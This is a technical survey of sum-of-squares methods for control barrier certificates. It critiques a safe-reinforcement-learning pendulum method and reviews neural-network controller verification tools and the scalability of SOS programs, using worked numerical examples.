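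The constraint can be impossible to satisfy even when a pendulum can still stop safely. Suppose a controller balances a 1 kg mass upright on a 1 m rod, with a torque limit of 15 N·m and a time step of 0.05 seconds, and h = 1 − θ², where θ is the angle from upright in radians. If the pendulum is at 0.5 rad and moving outwards at 1 rad/s, full braking torque stops it near 0.55 rad, well short of the limit of 1 rad. But it still moves outwards by about 0.04 rad during the first step, so h decreases and no allowed torque satisfies the constraint. An h that also depends on the angular velocity can avoid this problem, but then it has to meet much the same strict requirement as a Lyapunov function.

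### The constraint on the unsafe regions

The constraint that −Δh − Mμ be SOS is supposed to drive the system away from the unsafe regions. Huang and colleagues do not state whether μ is positive or negative in an unsafe region, and neither sign has the intended effect.

If μ ≥ 0 describes the unsafe region, the constraint gives Δh ≤ 0 there, so a state that has entered the region cannot recover by increasing h to move back towards the safe set.

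If the unsafe region is instead where μ < 0, the constraint gives Δh ≤ 0 everywhere outside it. That includes the safe set, where the other constraint requires Δh ≥ 0, so Δh must be zero there. Under a polynomial controller, Δh is a polynomial, and a polynomial that is zero on a region with an interior is zero everywhere, so h could never change. The pendulum could move along a curve of constant h but could not approach the upright position from a state with a lower h.

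The one-state system from the beginning of the report makes this concrete. Its discrete-time version is

x⁺ = x + τ(x + u)

with time step τ. Under the controller u = −kx this becomes x⁺ = ρx with ρ = 1 + τ − τk, and for h = 1 − x² the change is Δh = (1 − ρ²)x². The constraint on the safe set requires |ρ| ≤ 1. If the states x ≥ 2 are unsafe, the constraint on the unsafe region requires |ρ| ≥ 1 for either sign of μ. Only ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 remain. With ρ = 1 the state does not move, and with ρ = −1 it jumps to its mirror image at every step.

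A likely explanation is that −Δh is a misprint for −h. The constraint would then require h to be negative on the unsafe region, which is a standard part of a barrier certificate. That condition does not involve the controller, so an engineer could check it once, before training.

### A slack that does not measure the input

Huang and colleagues want the smallest controller that satisfies the constraints. They remark that this minimum is hard to define for a polynomial and replace it with two steps:

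1. Keep the current controller and find the L for which Δh − Lh − ε₁ is SOS with the largest ε₁.
2. Keep this L and find the controller for which Δh − Lh − ε₂ is SOS with the smallest ε₂.

Both steps also include the constraint on the unsafe regions, and both ε₁ and ε₂ are meant to be positive. But a positive ε₁ would make h grow by at least ε₁ at every step, forever. If h is bounded above on the safe set, as any polynomial is on a closed and bounded set, this is impossible, and ε₁ can be at most zero.

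In the controller step, ε₂ is a safety margin, and minimising it removes the margin without reducing the input. In the one-state example with τ = 0.05, the gains k = 1 and k = 41 both satisfy every constraint with ε₂ = 0, so both score the same in the program. At x = 1, the first gives an input of −1 and the second gives −41. Neither step includes the input limits, which would have excluded the larger gain.

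Once the program includes the actor, the intended objective as printed minimises the size of the whole action, u_actor + u_past + u_new, whereas a safety filter minimises the change to the proposed action. If the constant term of the correction is free, the correction can cancel any value the actor proposes, and the machine would then carry out the same action whatever the actor had learned.

### The mean without its uncertainty

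The constraints contain only the Gaussian process's mean m, as in Han and Huang's work on regions of attraction, so the program proves safety only for d = m. Huang and colleagues nevertheless give a probability that the true system is safe, (1 − δ)ᵏ after k measurements, of the same kind as Han and Huang's.

In the one-state example with one measurement, the estimate was m = 0.431x and the true function was d = 0.5x. A gain of 1.431 cancels the drift of the estimated system, so h stays constant and the program accepts this gain. In the true system, x grows by a factor of 1 + 0.069τ at each step, so a state at the boundary leaves the safe set on the next step.

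*Data-Driven Safe Control of Discrete-Time Non-Linear Systems* (Zheng, Miller and Sznaier, 2024) uses an SOS program to prove the existence of a policy that can safely stabilise every system compatible with the measurements. This policy may be acausal, meaning it may use information a real controller would not yet have, so the proof alone does not supply a controller that can be run.

### The pendulum experiment

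Huang and colleagues tested their method on the simulated pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a set of standard reinforcement learning tasks. The pendulum has the mass, length and torque limit used above, and its angle must stay between −1 and 1 rad. They replaced the sine with a Chebyshev interpolant for angles between −3 and 3 rad. Training lasted 150 episodes of 200 steps, or 25 minutes of simulated time.

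They compared three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Safety correction | Angle limit during training |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG alone | none | no protection |
| DDPG with a quadratic program | linear barrier functions | sometimes violated |
| DDPG with the SOS program | polynomial barrier function | never violated |

The reported reward, θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001u², is really a cost, so lower values are better. The SOS version had the lowest average cost and kept the angular velocity lower than the other two did. It also brought the pendulum to rest faster and more smoothly than the version with the quadratic program.

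These results show that the combination can work on a small task, but they give little support to the guarantee. Huang and colleagues plot the largest angle in each episode but do not report how often or how far the quadratic-program version exceeded the limit. They also do not report repeated runs with different random seeds, although reinforcement learning results often vary considerably between seeds. Even if the 150 episodes were independent and equally risky, a run without violations would rule out only violation rates above about 2% per episode with 95% confidence. Training episodes do not meet either assumption, because the actor keeps changing.

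The comparison also changes both the shape of the barrier and the type of program, so it cannot show which change helped. A fairer test would give the quadratic program and the SOS program the same safe set. Huang and colleagues published their code, but they do not state in the paper which h they used, so a reader of the paper cannot check whether h is a valid barrier under the torque limit. The program behind the results may differ from the printed one, since the printed constraints allow almost no useful controller.

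### An error that depends on the torque

To create an unknown part, Huang and colleagues gave the model a mass of 1.4 kg and a length of 1.4 m instead of the true 1 kg and 1 m. The error in length changes the effect of gravity, and a function of the state can describe that change. But both errors also change the angular acceleration per unit of torque, 1/(ml²), which is 1 for the true pendulum and about 0.36 for the model.

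The real pendulum therefore reacts about 2.7 times as strongly to each correction as the model predicts. At the full 15 N·m, the missing acceleration is about 9.5 rad/s², nearly as much as gravity can produce. The unknown part d(x) depends only on the state, so it cannot represent this error. The Gaussian process treats the difference as a property of the state or as noise, even though the same state can produce different data when the actor chooses a different torque. Devonport and colleagues handled a similar dependence on the input by making the torque command an additional state.

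The printed equations also give the gravity term opposite signs. In the second-order equation, gravity pushes the pendulum away from θ = 0, as it does near the upright position. In the state-space form, gravity pulls it back toward θ = 0, which makes θ = 0 the stable hanging position, where staying within 1 rad is much easier.

### Solving the program during training

Huang and colleagues describe u_new as a real-time value that depends on the current state and on the other two terms. If the sum-of-squares program runs at every step, one training run requires solving it 30,000 times, with two semidefinite programs each time. On a physical pendulum, the controller would have to solve both within the 0.05 seconds between steps. Huang and colleagues say the computation takes longer than with the quadratic program, but they give no times.

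The pendulum paper proposes higher-dimensional systems as future work. The pendulum has only two states, so its polynomials are short. In Dai and Permenter's search, one program for a quadrotor with 13 states took about ten minutes, which is too slow for a controller that must act 20 times a second.

It is also doubtful that the loop needs an SOS program. An SOS proof stays valid until h or the model changes, so the engineer could solve the program once after each model update and use an ordinary safety filter at each step. With a single input, the filter would only have to handle one polynomial inequality in one variable per step. This would keep the correction during training and the polynomial barrier, with a fraction of the computation.

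### Why discrete time makes the search nonconvex

In continuous time, the search for a controller is convex once h and the multipliers have fixed values. Discrete time removes this advantage, because the controller determines x⁺ and the program then inserts x⁺ into h. For the one-state system with h = 1 − x²,

- in continuous time, ḣ = 2(k − 1)x², which is linear in k;
- in discrete time, h(x⁺) = 1 − (1 + τ − τk)²x², which is quadratic in k.

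Huang and colleagues' controller step has this form whenever h has degree two or more, although they do not mention the difficulty. If their code uses ḣ in place of Δh, the step is convex, but the proof then applies to continuous time and does not cover a torque held constant for 0.05 seconds. The earlier method avoids the problem because its linear barriers make h(x⁺) linear in the action, so a quadratic program suffices.

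In this example the square leaves the set of valid gains convex, because |1 + τ − τk| ≤ 1 holds for every k in the interval from 1 to 1 + 2/τ. Now suppose that an obstacle fills the interval from −1 to 1 and the state must stay *outside* it, so that h = x² − 1. The condition becomes |1 + τ − τk| ≥ 1. With τ = 0.05, both k = 1 and k = 41 satisfy it, but their average, k = 21, sends every state to x = 0, the middle of the obstacle. The set of valid gains has a gap, so no reformulation in k alone can make the problem convex.

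The gain of 41 shows another weakness of discrete-time conditions. With this gain, the state jumps from one side of the obstacle to the other in a single step. The condition holds because both endpoints are safe, but a physical machine would pass through the obstacle.

### Replacing the squares

Shakhesi, Heemels and Katriniok (2025), in *Synthesis of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions for Polynomial Systems*, make the controller step convex by replacing each product of inputs with a new unknown polynomial. Extra SOS conditions ensure that the replacement never makes h(x⁺) look larger than it is. Their barrier condition is

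h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ₀)h(x)

with a rate γ₀ above 0 and at most 1. At γ₀ = 1 it is plain invariance, while Huang and colleagues' constraint corresponds to γ₀ = 0. The rate is an unknown in the controller step, so here the SOS program really does tune a setting of the safety condition.

For a single input, let v replace u². What the program has to prove about v depends on the sign of the coefficient of u² in h(x⁺). With h = 1 − x² this coefficient is −τ², so a large input lowers h(x⁺) and v must be at least u². That holds exactly when the matrix with rows

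(1, u), (u, v)

has no negative eigenvalue. The matrix is linear in u and v, so the condition fits into a semidefinite program, and nothing is lost because v may equal u².

With h = x² − 1 the coefficient is +τ², and v must be at most u². This condition is not convex, so Shakhesi and colleagues use the stricter condition v ≤ 0 instead. In the obstacle example, the original condition allows gains up to 1 and from 1 + 2/τ upwards. The stricter one allows gains only up to (2 + τ)/(2 + 2τ), which is 0.976 for τ = 0.05 and 0.75 for τ = 1. This lowers the limit of 1 only slightly when the time step is short, and excluding the large gains does no harm because they make the system jump across the obstacle.

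The replacement is looser for products of two different inputs. Where u₁u₂ has a negative coefficient, the conditions require its replacement to be at least (u₁² + u₂²)/2. If u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the product is −1, but the replacement is at least 1. Shakhesi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra conditions make the method conservative. They say the best case is a circular certified set, because then only the matrix condition is necessary.

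The search alternates between the controller and the barrier and must start from a valid quadratic h. The first controller step may still have no solution, in which case another h must be tried. Once that step succeeds, the algorithm can stall only by failing to enlarge the set. For barriers of higher degree, Shakhesi and colleagues either apply the replacement repeatedly, to handle cubes and higher powers, or keep the controller from the quadratic search and improve only h. The second option takes less computation but may gain little when the input limits are tight. Neither version accounts for disturbances, which Shakhesi and colleagues leave to future work.

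### Two examples and what they certify

Shakhesi and colleagues' larger example is a cart that balances a pole, with four states and a force limit of 5. The search took about 15 rounds of 20 seconds each and produced a barrier of degree four with γ₀ = 0.8. The certified set came close to the largest possible one.

The problem effectively has only two states, the pole's angle and angular velocity, because the safety limit concerns only these and the cart's position and speed do not affect them. The final h and controller also leave out the cart's states. The printed equations do not describe a cart-pole in discrete time. They set the next angle equal to the current angular velocity, which no time step can produce, and the matrix entries match the usual continuous-time model. The example therefore tests the algorithm on a valid discrete-time system, but the certificate does not apply to a real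 cart-pole.

The other example has two states and two inputs, each between −1.5 and 1.5. About 60 rounds of 5 seconds each enlarged a small disc until the limits of the safe region prevented further growth. The program maximised γ₀ and returned γ₀ = 1. The discrete-time model comes from a continuous one by a forward Euler step, which holds the current rate of change constant for one second. That is too long for this system. Without input, small deviations from the origin grow by up to a factor of 2.6 per second in the discrete model but 5.0 in the continuous one. A controller that holds its input for a second would need a certificate for the faster growth.

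### A convex joint search for linear systems

Another method from 2025, by Chaubey and colleagues, finds the barrier and the controller together in one convex program. It applies to uncertain linear systems and requires a quadratic barrier and a linear controller.

A change of variables that is standard in linear control shows how such restrictions help. In the one-state example, let h = 1 − x²/q, so that the certified set is |x| ≤ √q, and search for q and y = kq instead of q and k. Multiplying the condition |1 + τ − τk| ≤ 1 by q gives

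|(1 + τ)q − τy| ≤ q

which amounts to two linear inequalities in q and y. The input limit |u| ≤ 2 becomes y² ≤ 4q, and this holds exactly when the matrix with rows (4, y) and (y, q) has no negative eigenvalue. Maximising q gives q = 4 and y = 4, so the gain is k = 1 and the certified set is |x| ≤ 2. This is the largest possible set, which the alternating search in continuous time only approached round by round.

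The substitution no longer removes the products of unknowns when the dynamics have a cubic term or the barrier has degree four. Chaubey and colleagues still describe discrete-time barrier synthesis for general nonlinear systems as challenging.

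## Neural-network controllers replaced by polynomials for checking

An SOS program that corrects a network's output at every step, as in the pendulum experiment, has to keep running while the machine operates. The alternative is to train the network first and then prove that it keeps the system safe without correction.

That proof requires the barrier condition, which contains the controller u(x), to be polynomial. Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The usual activations are tanh and the sigmoid, which contain exponentials, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. None of these is a polynomial. Squaring is a polynomial activation, but five layers of it would give a controller of degree 32.

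Lifting made the turning vehicle's equations exactly polynomial, and adding a variable y = tanh x would do the same here. But no polynomial equation relates y to x, just as none relates eˣ to x.

To check a neural-network controller with sum-of-squares programming, engineers can either replace the whole network with a polynomial and treat the difference as a disturbance, or keep every neuron and describe its activation with polynomial inequalities.

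### A polynomial and an error band

In the earlier example ẋ = x + u, the one-neuron network u = −2 tanh x keeps the state within ±c for every c up to about 1.91. Beyond that, the input is too weak to cancel the drift.

On the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, the best linear replacement is u = −1.374x, with an error ε of at most 0.251 in magnitude. The closed loop becomes ẋ = −0.374x + ε. At x = c, ẋ is never positive if c is at least 0.67, so the replacement certifies every interval [−c, c] with c between 0.67 and 1.5. Smaller intervals fail because the error bound stays the same near x = 0, while the network's output shrinks. A constant error bound can therefore prove that the state stays in a set but not that it settles at the equilibrium.

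Whether a linear replacement works also depends on the size of the box. On the interval from −3 to 3, no linear replacement yields a certificate, because the curve is too flat at the ends and too steep in the middle for a line to fit well. The engineer then needs a higher-degree polynomial or a smaller box.

### Training, checking and retraining

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, build a loop around this replacement:

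1. Train a network with DDPG, using the distance to the unsafe states as the reward.
2. Compute a polynomial k̃(x) and a bound μ on its distance from the network over the whole domain.
3. Search for a barrier h and the largest scaled copy of the required starting set for which h proves safety.
4. If this copy contains the required set, stop. Otherwise change the coefficients of h as little as possible so that h = 0 separates the required set from the unsafe states, and return to step 1. The reward now includes a penalty when the state is close to h = 0 and h is not increasing.

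In step 3, the error ε is an extra variable, and the condition for ḣ is that

∇h · f(x, k̃(x) + ε) − λh − ν(μ² − ε²) − ε₁

is SOS after correction terms for the domain, where ν is an SOS multiplier, λ has either sign and ε₁ is a small positive constant. This is the device that brought the uncertainty of a Gaussian process into the program. The size of the network makes no difference to this step, because the program contains only k̃ and μ. The unknown h multiplies the unknown λ, so the problem is bilinear. Yang and colleagues solve for all unknowns at once with PENBMI, the solver that Schonger and colleagues used to fit robot motions, instead of alternating.

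Their worked example is Prajna and Jadbabaie's system with p = 1 and an input added to the second equation:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂ + u.

The state starts in a disc of radius 1.1 around (1.5, 0) and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (−1, −1). With the first network, the program certified a starting disc of radius 0.90, which was too small. After one retraining, with two hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons, the program certified a radius of 1.105.

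The example shows how the loop runs, but it doesn't need a controller. With u = 0, the final barrier that Yang and colleagues print still meets every condition, and ḣ is at least about 1.4 along the whole curve h = 0. The uncontrolled system is already safe by their definition, which covers a trajectory only until it leaves the box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 3. Some uncontrolled trajectories do leave the box, such as the one from (2.6, 0), which exits to the right.

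### Where the error bound comes from

The guarantee depends on μ. Yang and colleagues use a Bernstein polynomial, which they build from the network's values on a regular grid after scaling the domain to a box with sides of length one. With degree dⱼ in the variable xⱼ, the error is at most

(L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ)

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, a bound on how much its output changes per unit of distance in the scaled box.

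The formula cannot have produced the error bound of 0.05 given for the first network's cubic polynomial in the example. This cubic changes by about 1.9 between the points (3, −3) and (3, −2), so a network within 0.05 of it changes by at least 1.8. Rescaling the box from six units wide to unit width multiplies that slope by six, so L is at least 11. With degree three in each variable, the formula then gives an error of at least 4.5. The printed cubic also lacks terms such as x₁²x₂², which a Bernstein polynomial of that degree would normally have. A fitted cubic with an error bound from a fine grid of samples could be sound, but Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this.

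The formula becomes unusable in higher dimensions. Even with L = 1 in the scaled box, an error of 0.05 requires degree 100n in each of n variables. That takes 201² = 40,401 network evaluations for two variables and 1,201¹², or about 9 × 10³⁶, for 12. Low degrees don't help much, because with degree one in each variable the bound is (L/2)√n, no better than the bound for a constant equal to the network's output at the centre of the box.

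The polynomial also has to fit into the SOS program. A polynomial of degree one in each of 12 variables can include the term x₁x₂…x₁₂, which has total degree 12. A full Gram matrix for degree 12 has 18,564 rows, and the program has to match about 2.7 million coefficients. Sampling the error on a grid avoids the high degree, but the number of points still grows exponentially with dimension, and ten points per variable make 10¹² points in 12 dimensions. The formula covers the worst function with a given L, and a smooth network may be much easier to approximate. Proving that a particular network is easier still requires information about the network over the whole box.

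### Twelve benchmarks

Yang and colleagues compared their tool, SRLBC, with nncontroller, from *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). nncontroller trains one network as the controller and another as the barrier, then verifies the barrier. The time limit for nncontroller was 10,000 seconds.

| Systems | States | SRLBC controller (hidden layers × neurons) | Degree of h | SRLBC (s) | nncontroller (s) |
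|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1–C4 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 2 (C4: 4) | 36–55 | 7–21 |
| C5 | 3 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 56 | 32 |
| C6 | 4 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 46 | 79 |
| C7 | 4 | 5 × 30 | 4 | 41 | 185 |
| C8 | 5 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 423 | 2,217 |
| C9 | 6 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 383 | failed |
| C10 | 6 | 5 × 30 | 4 | 943 | failed |
| C11 | 7 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 1,829 | failed |
| C12 | 9 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 6,209 | failed |

SRLBC solved all 12 systems in at most three rounds. On the eight that nncontroller also solved, SRLBC averaged 92 seconds and nncontroller 323, but nearly all of that difference comes from C8. Without C8, the averages are 44 and 48 seconds. SRLBC's success on systems with more than five states is a stronger result than its speed.

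Its running times still grow steeply. Outside the table, Yang and colleagues report a system with 12 states that took about 15 hours (54,314 seconds). They say that nncontroller failed on this system, but not how long they ran it. They also don't give the polynomial's degree or error bound for any of these systems, so it is unclear how the larger ones avoided the growth described above.

### Retraining may never end

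Yang and colleagues state that their procedure is sound but may not terminate. A safe controller may have no barrier of the chosen degree, or there may be no multipliers of the chosen degree that prove the barrier valid. PENBMI may also fail to find a certificate that exists, because the problem is nonconvex. When the procedure fails, they suggest raising the degrees of the multipliers.

Retraining is also not guaranteed to enlarge the certified region, because each round produces a new network. In an alternating search, each round can keep the previous certificate, so the certified set need not shrink. Here the adjusted h affects the network only through the reward, and the penalty applies only where |h| < 0.1. In the worked example this strip is less than 0.01 wide, so a simulated trajectory can easily step across it without a penalty. Multiplying h by ten would make the strip ten times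 narrower, even though h would still describe the same set.

The penalty also steers the network towards one particular barrier h, so a network that would be safe with a different h can still lose reward. Yang and colleagues observed that for most systems the first network was already nearly safe. This explains the small number of rounds, but it doesn't show how the loop behaves when the first network is far from safe.

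### Learning the barrier before the proof

The bilinear search in step 3 becomes convex if h is known beforehand. In *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues therefore use a neural network to generate a candidate h. The network multiplies the outputs of its layers instead of applying activation functions, so its output is a polynomial. Training adjusts the coefficients until the barrier conditions hold at sampled states.

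The SOS step then only checks the candidate h. With h fixed, the conditions on the starting states, the unsafe states and ḣ no longer share any unknowns, so the tool SynHbc solves them as separate semidefinite programs. If the system switches between several sets of equations, each jump adds another program. When a check fails, SynHbc searches for the state that violates the condition most, collects more violations around it and retrains with these counterexamples.

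This loop can also get stuck when h is valid but its proof needs multipliers of a higher degree than the check uses. The check then fails, but no counterexample exists to train on.

SynHbc solved 34 of 36 benchmarks. PENBMI, which searches for h and the multipliers together, solved 16, and convex programs with λ fixed in advance solved 17. On the eight systems with nine or more states, PENBMI always exceeded its one-hour limit, while SynHbc took between 37 and 2,169 seconds. For the largest system, with 23 states, the SOS checks took 1,980 of SynHbc's 1,995 seconds. SynHbc failed on two systems, with three and four states, that PENBMI solved within about five seconds each, so a learned candidate does not always replace a joint search. Where a fixed λ worked, it was often faster than SynHbc, taking 28 seconds compared with 80 on a system with 15 states.

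None of these 36 systems has a neural controller. *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to systems that do. It replaces the controller with a polynomial of bounded error and uses three SOS feasibility checks instead of an SMT solver. *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations* (Sha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had also replaced the controller this way, but used SMT solvers to confirm the candidates.

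*Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes NBCRL, a tool that trains a controller by reinforcement learning, encloses it in a polynomial with an error band, and then looks for a learned barrier that passes an SOS check. If none passes, NBCRL uses the failed barrier as a penalty in the reward and retrains the controller. The paper reports success on systems with up to 12 states. SRLBC reached the same dimension in 2021, when the SOS program was used to find the barrier rather than to check a learned one.

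Like the earlier loop, NBCRL is not guaranteed to finish. The example script in its published code, mxrush129's *NBCRL*, allows ten rounds of controller training, with at most five attempts to find a barrier in each. If all of them fail, the script ends without a certificate.

### Describing each neuron exactly

The other way round the problem needs no approximation for a ReLU network. A neuron's output y = max(0, z), where z is its weighted input, is the only number that satisfies

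y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation restricts y to 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger. Writing these conditions for every neuron, each with its own extra variable y, describes the network exactly at every state, without a box or a Lipschitz constant.

For tanh the usual description is looser. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest one, which requires that y lie between −1 and 1 and that y(z − y) ≥ 0, which places y between 0 and z. Many values of y satisfy this for the same z, and a proof has to cover all of them. In the example with u = −2 tanh x, the description allows y = 0 at every state, which means no control, so it cannot certify any interval.

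Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose changing the activation instead. They replace tanh z with

y = cz / √(1 + c²z²)

which has the same general shape but satisfies the polynomial equation y²(1 + c²z²) = c²z², with zy ≥ 0 to fix the sign. For c = 1.171 it differs from tanh by at most about 0.044. A similar function, with y(y − z) equal to a constant, replaces softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In the one-neuron example, the new activation keeps the state within ±c for every c up to 1.81 instead of 1.91, and the description leaves exactly one input at each state. An engineer can train a network with these activations from the start. For an existing tanh network, each neuron needs a further variable for the difference, and Detailleur and colleagues leave a closer study of that case to later work.

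### What exactness costs

The drawback is the number of variables. Detailleur and colleagues work in discrete time, so the program needs the state, the input and every neuron's output both now and one step later. In their larger example, the system has two states and one input, and the network has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons plus two neurons that enforce the input limit. That makes 15 variables at each of the two steps, or 30 in total. A full Gram matrix for polynomials of degree six in 30 variables has 5,456 rows, and they used only some of the monomials. SRLBC's larger controllers had 150 neurons, which would add 300 variables. Quadratic polynomials keep the growth moderate, and Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues cite earlier results in which the method scaled to large networks. They also note that deciding stability is NP-hard in general even with a single neuron, so an exact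 description of the network does not make the proof easy to find.

Detailleur and colleagues search for a Lyapunov function V that falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step. V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so it can bend where the network does. For proofs that hold only in a region, the earlier SOS procedure fixed the region first, then used a second program to find a level set of V inside it. But V can fall throughout a fixed region even when the system is unstable. For x⁺ = 2x, V = (x² − 4)²/5 falls by more than x² at every nonzero state with x² ≤ 1/4, because V has a local maximum at the origin. The new procedure also searches for the region and requires that no trajectory leave it. It starts from a linearised model and alternates between solving for the region and solving for the multipliers.

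They tested it on a network trained with 62,500 samples to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The system is

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1u, |u| ≤ 1

and no controller can bring it back once |x₂| reaches 2. The search stopped after seven rounds, when the solver reported one of the programs infeasible at its numerical tolerance. At x₁ = 0, the region they print covers |x₂| up to about 0.93. It is smaller than the set of states from which the original controller can plan, but it includes some states outside that set. They suspect the starting point of the search for the region's shape.

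The other example is a mass on a spring, controlled by a hand-built network of two softplus-like neurons. One program proved the system stable from every state. Detailleur and colleagues report no computing times for either example. They also do not compute the region that the earlier SOS procedure would have certified for the same network, so any gain in tightness is unmeasured.

Both results prove only stability. Neither program includes a set of unsafe states, so a trajectory can pass through an obstacle on its way to the equilibrium. Because no trajectory leaves the certified region in the second example, an engineer could turn that result into a barrier certificate by adding one SOS condition to prove that the region contains no unsafe state. In discrete time, the certificate would cover only the sampling instants.

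## A humanoid model with thirty states: how the programs grow and what cheaper substitutes give up

Detailleur and colleagues' larger program reached 30 variables because it described every neuron. A humanoid robot can have 30 state variables before the program includes any network, sine or disturbance. Whether a solver can handle a program of this size depends largely on two numbers that an engineer can compute in advance.

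### Counting rows and equations

A monomial of degree at most d in n variables is a product of d factors, each either a variable or 1. The order of the factors does not matter, so there are C(n + d, d) such monomials, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. The Gram matrix Q of a polynomial of degree 2d has one row for each of these monomials. The polynomial has C(n + 2d, 2d) coefficients, and each gives one linear equation.

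| Variables | Rows, degree 4 | Equations, degree 4 | Rows, degree 6 | Equations, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 84 | 924 |
| 12 | 91 | 1,820 | 455 | 18,564 |
| 30 | 496 | 46,376 | 5,456 | 1,947,792 |

For a fixed degree, these numbers grow only polynomially in n, but the powers are high. Doubling a large n multiplies the number of equations by about 16 at degree four and by about 64 at degree six.

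### What an interior-point solver has to store

*A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) attributes the limits of interior-point solvers to the large dense matrices they compute and store at every iteration. The largest is usually the matrix of the linear system that determines the next step. It has a row and a column for each coefficient equation, and it is dense even though each equation contains only a few entries of Q.

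The solver's symmetric matrix has one row and one column per equation. At eight bytes per number, it takes up about 17 GB for 46,376 equations and about 30 TB for 1,947,792. Storing only half of the matrix halves the memory needed. Factorising a matrix with n rows takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. At 100 billion operations per second, the factorisation takes five and a half minutes per iteration for the smaller system and 285 days for the larger one.

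Measured times fit this estimate. Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, used the interior-point solver MOSEK to compute lower bounds on the unit sphere for random polynomials whose terms all had degree four. The program took 82 seconds with 20 variables and 1,069 seconds with 25, an increase by a factor of 13. The number of equations grows by a factor of 2.3 between those sizes, and the cube of that factor is 12.4. With 30 variables, the dense matrix alone would have taken 13 GB of the machine's 16 GB of memory, and the program ran out of memory.

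Ahmadi and Majumdar concluded that, without special structure, SOS programs of degree four or six could handle roughly "a handful or a dozen variables". Part of that limit came from the hardware. A degree-four program in 30 variables needs a 17 GB matrix, which fits easily into the 128 GB machine that Dai and Permenter used for their quadrotor. Such a program is therefore no longer out of the question, though degree six in 30 variables still is for a solver of this kind.

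### What adds variables and degrees

The n in the table counts every variable in the program, not just the machine's states. Suppose a machine has 12 states, including three angles. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine brings the count to 15, two uncertain forces bring it to 17, and a proof over a finite time horizon adds time as the eighteenth variable. At degree six, going from 12 to 18 variables raises the number of equations from 18,564 to 134,596 and the size of the dense matrix from 2.8 GB to 145 GB.

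Time also increases the number of conditions. For a machine with one input and two input limits, the program that Chun and colleagues use to enlarge a backup set has seven SOS conditions and eleven SOS multipliers, each with its own Gram matrix. Four conditions and eight multipliers depend on time as well as on the state.

Multipliers raise the degree too. If V is quadratic and the dynamics are cubic, V̇ has degree four, and a quadratic multiplier on V̇ raises the condition to degree six. With 12 states, this step alone increases the number of equations tenfold. In *Sampling Quotient-Ring Sum-of-Squares Programs for Scalable Verification of Nonlinear Systems*, Shen and Tedrake (2020) therefore attribute the size of SOS programs more to the multipliers than to the solvers.

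### Balancing on one toe

*Control and Verification of High-Dimensional Systems with DSOS and SDSOS Programming* (Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake, 2014) presents a controller designed to balance a model of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, on its right toe. The model has 30 states and 14 inputs. A hinge without a motor connects the toe to the ground, so the robot can tip forwards and backwards but cannot slip. The model ignores collisions between the limbs. It also has no torque limits, which Majumdar and colleagues justify by the strength of the robot's hydraulic actuators.

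They replaced the equations of motion with their Taylor expansion to degree three around the balanced pose. They then searched for a quadratic Lyapunov function V and a linear controller that make the region V ≤ ρ as large as possible, alternating between groups of unknowns as in the earlier cases. V̇ has degree four. If the multiplier is quadratic, the main condition also has degree four in 30 variables, and its dense matrix alone would fill 17 GB. The full SOS program ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB.

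Majumdar and colleagues solved the problem on the same machine by imposing a stricter condition on the Gram matrix than positive semidefiniteness. The search converged in four or five rounds of about 4.5 minutes each. Ahmadi and Majumdar report a total of about 22.5 minutes.

### Diagonal dominance

A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalue, because its quadratic form can be written as a sum of squares. Each off-diagonal entry qᵢⱼ goes into a square, |qᵢⱼ|(zᵢ ± zⱼ)², which uses up |qᵢⱼ| from both the i-th and j-th diagonal entries. Dominance ensures that what remains on the diagonal is nonnegative. A polynomial with a diagonally dominant Gram matrix is called DSOS, for "diagonally dominant sum of squares".

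Replacing each absolute value |qᵢⱼ| with a new unknown tᵢⱼ, where −tᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢⱼ ≤ tᵢⱼ, makes the condition linear. The search for a DSOS polynomial is therefore a linear program, a simple and well-developed kind of constrained optimisation.

SDSOS polynomials form a larger class. Their Gram matrices are scaled diagonally dominant, meaning that they become diagonally dominant when one multiplies each row and the matching column by a suitable positive number. Equivalently, the matrix is a sum of matrices that each involve only two of the monomials and have no negative eigenvalue. For the two-by-two block with rows (a, b) and (b, c), this requires

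√((2b)² + (a − c)²) ≤ a + c.

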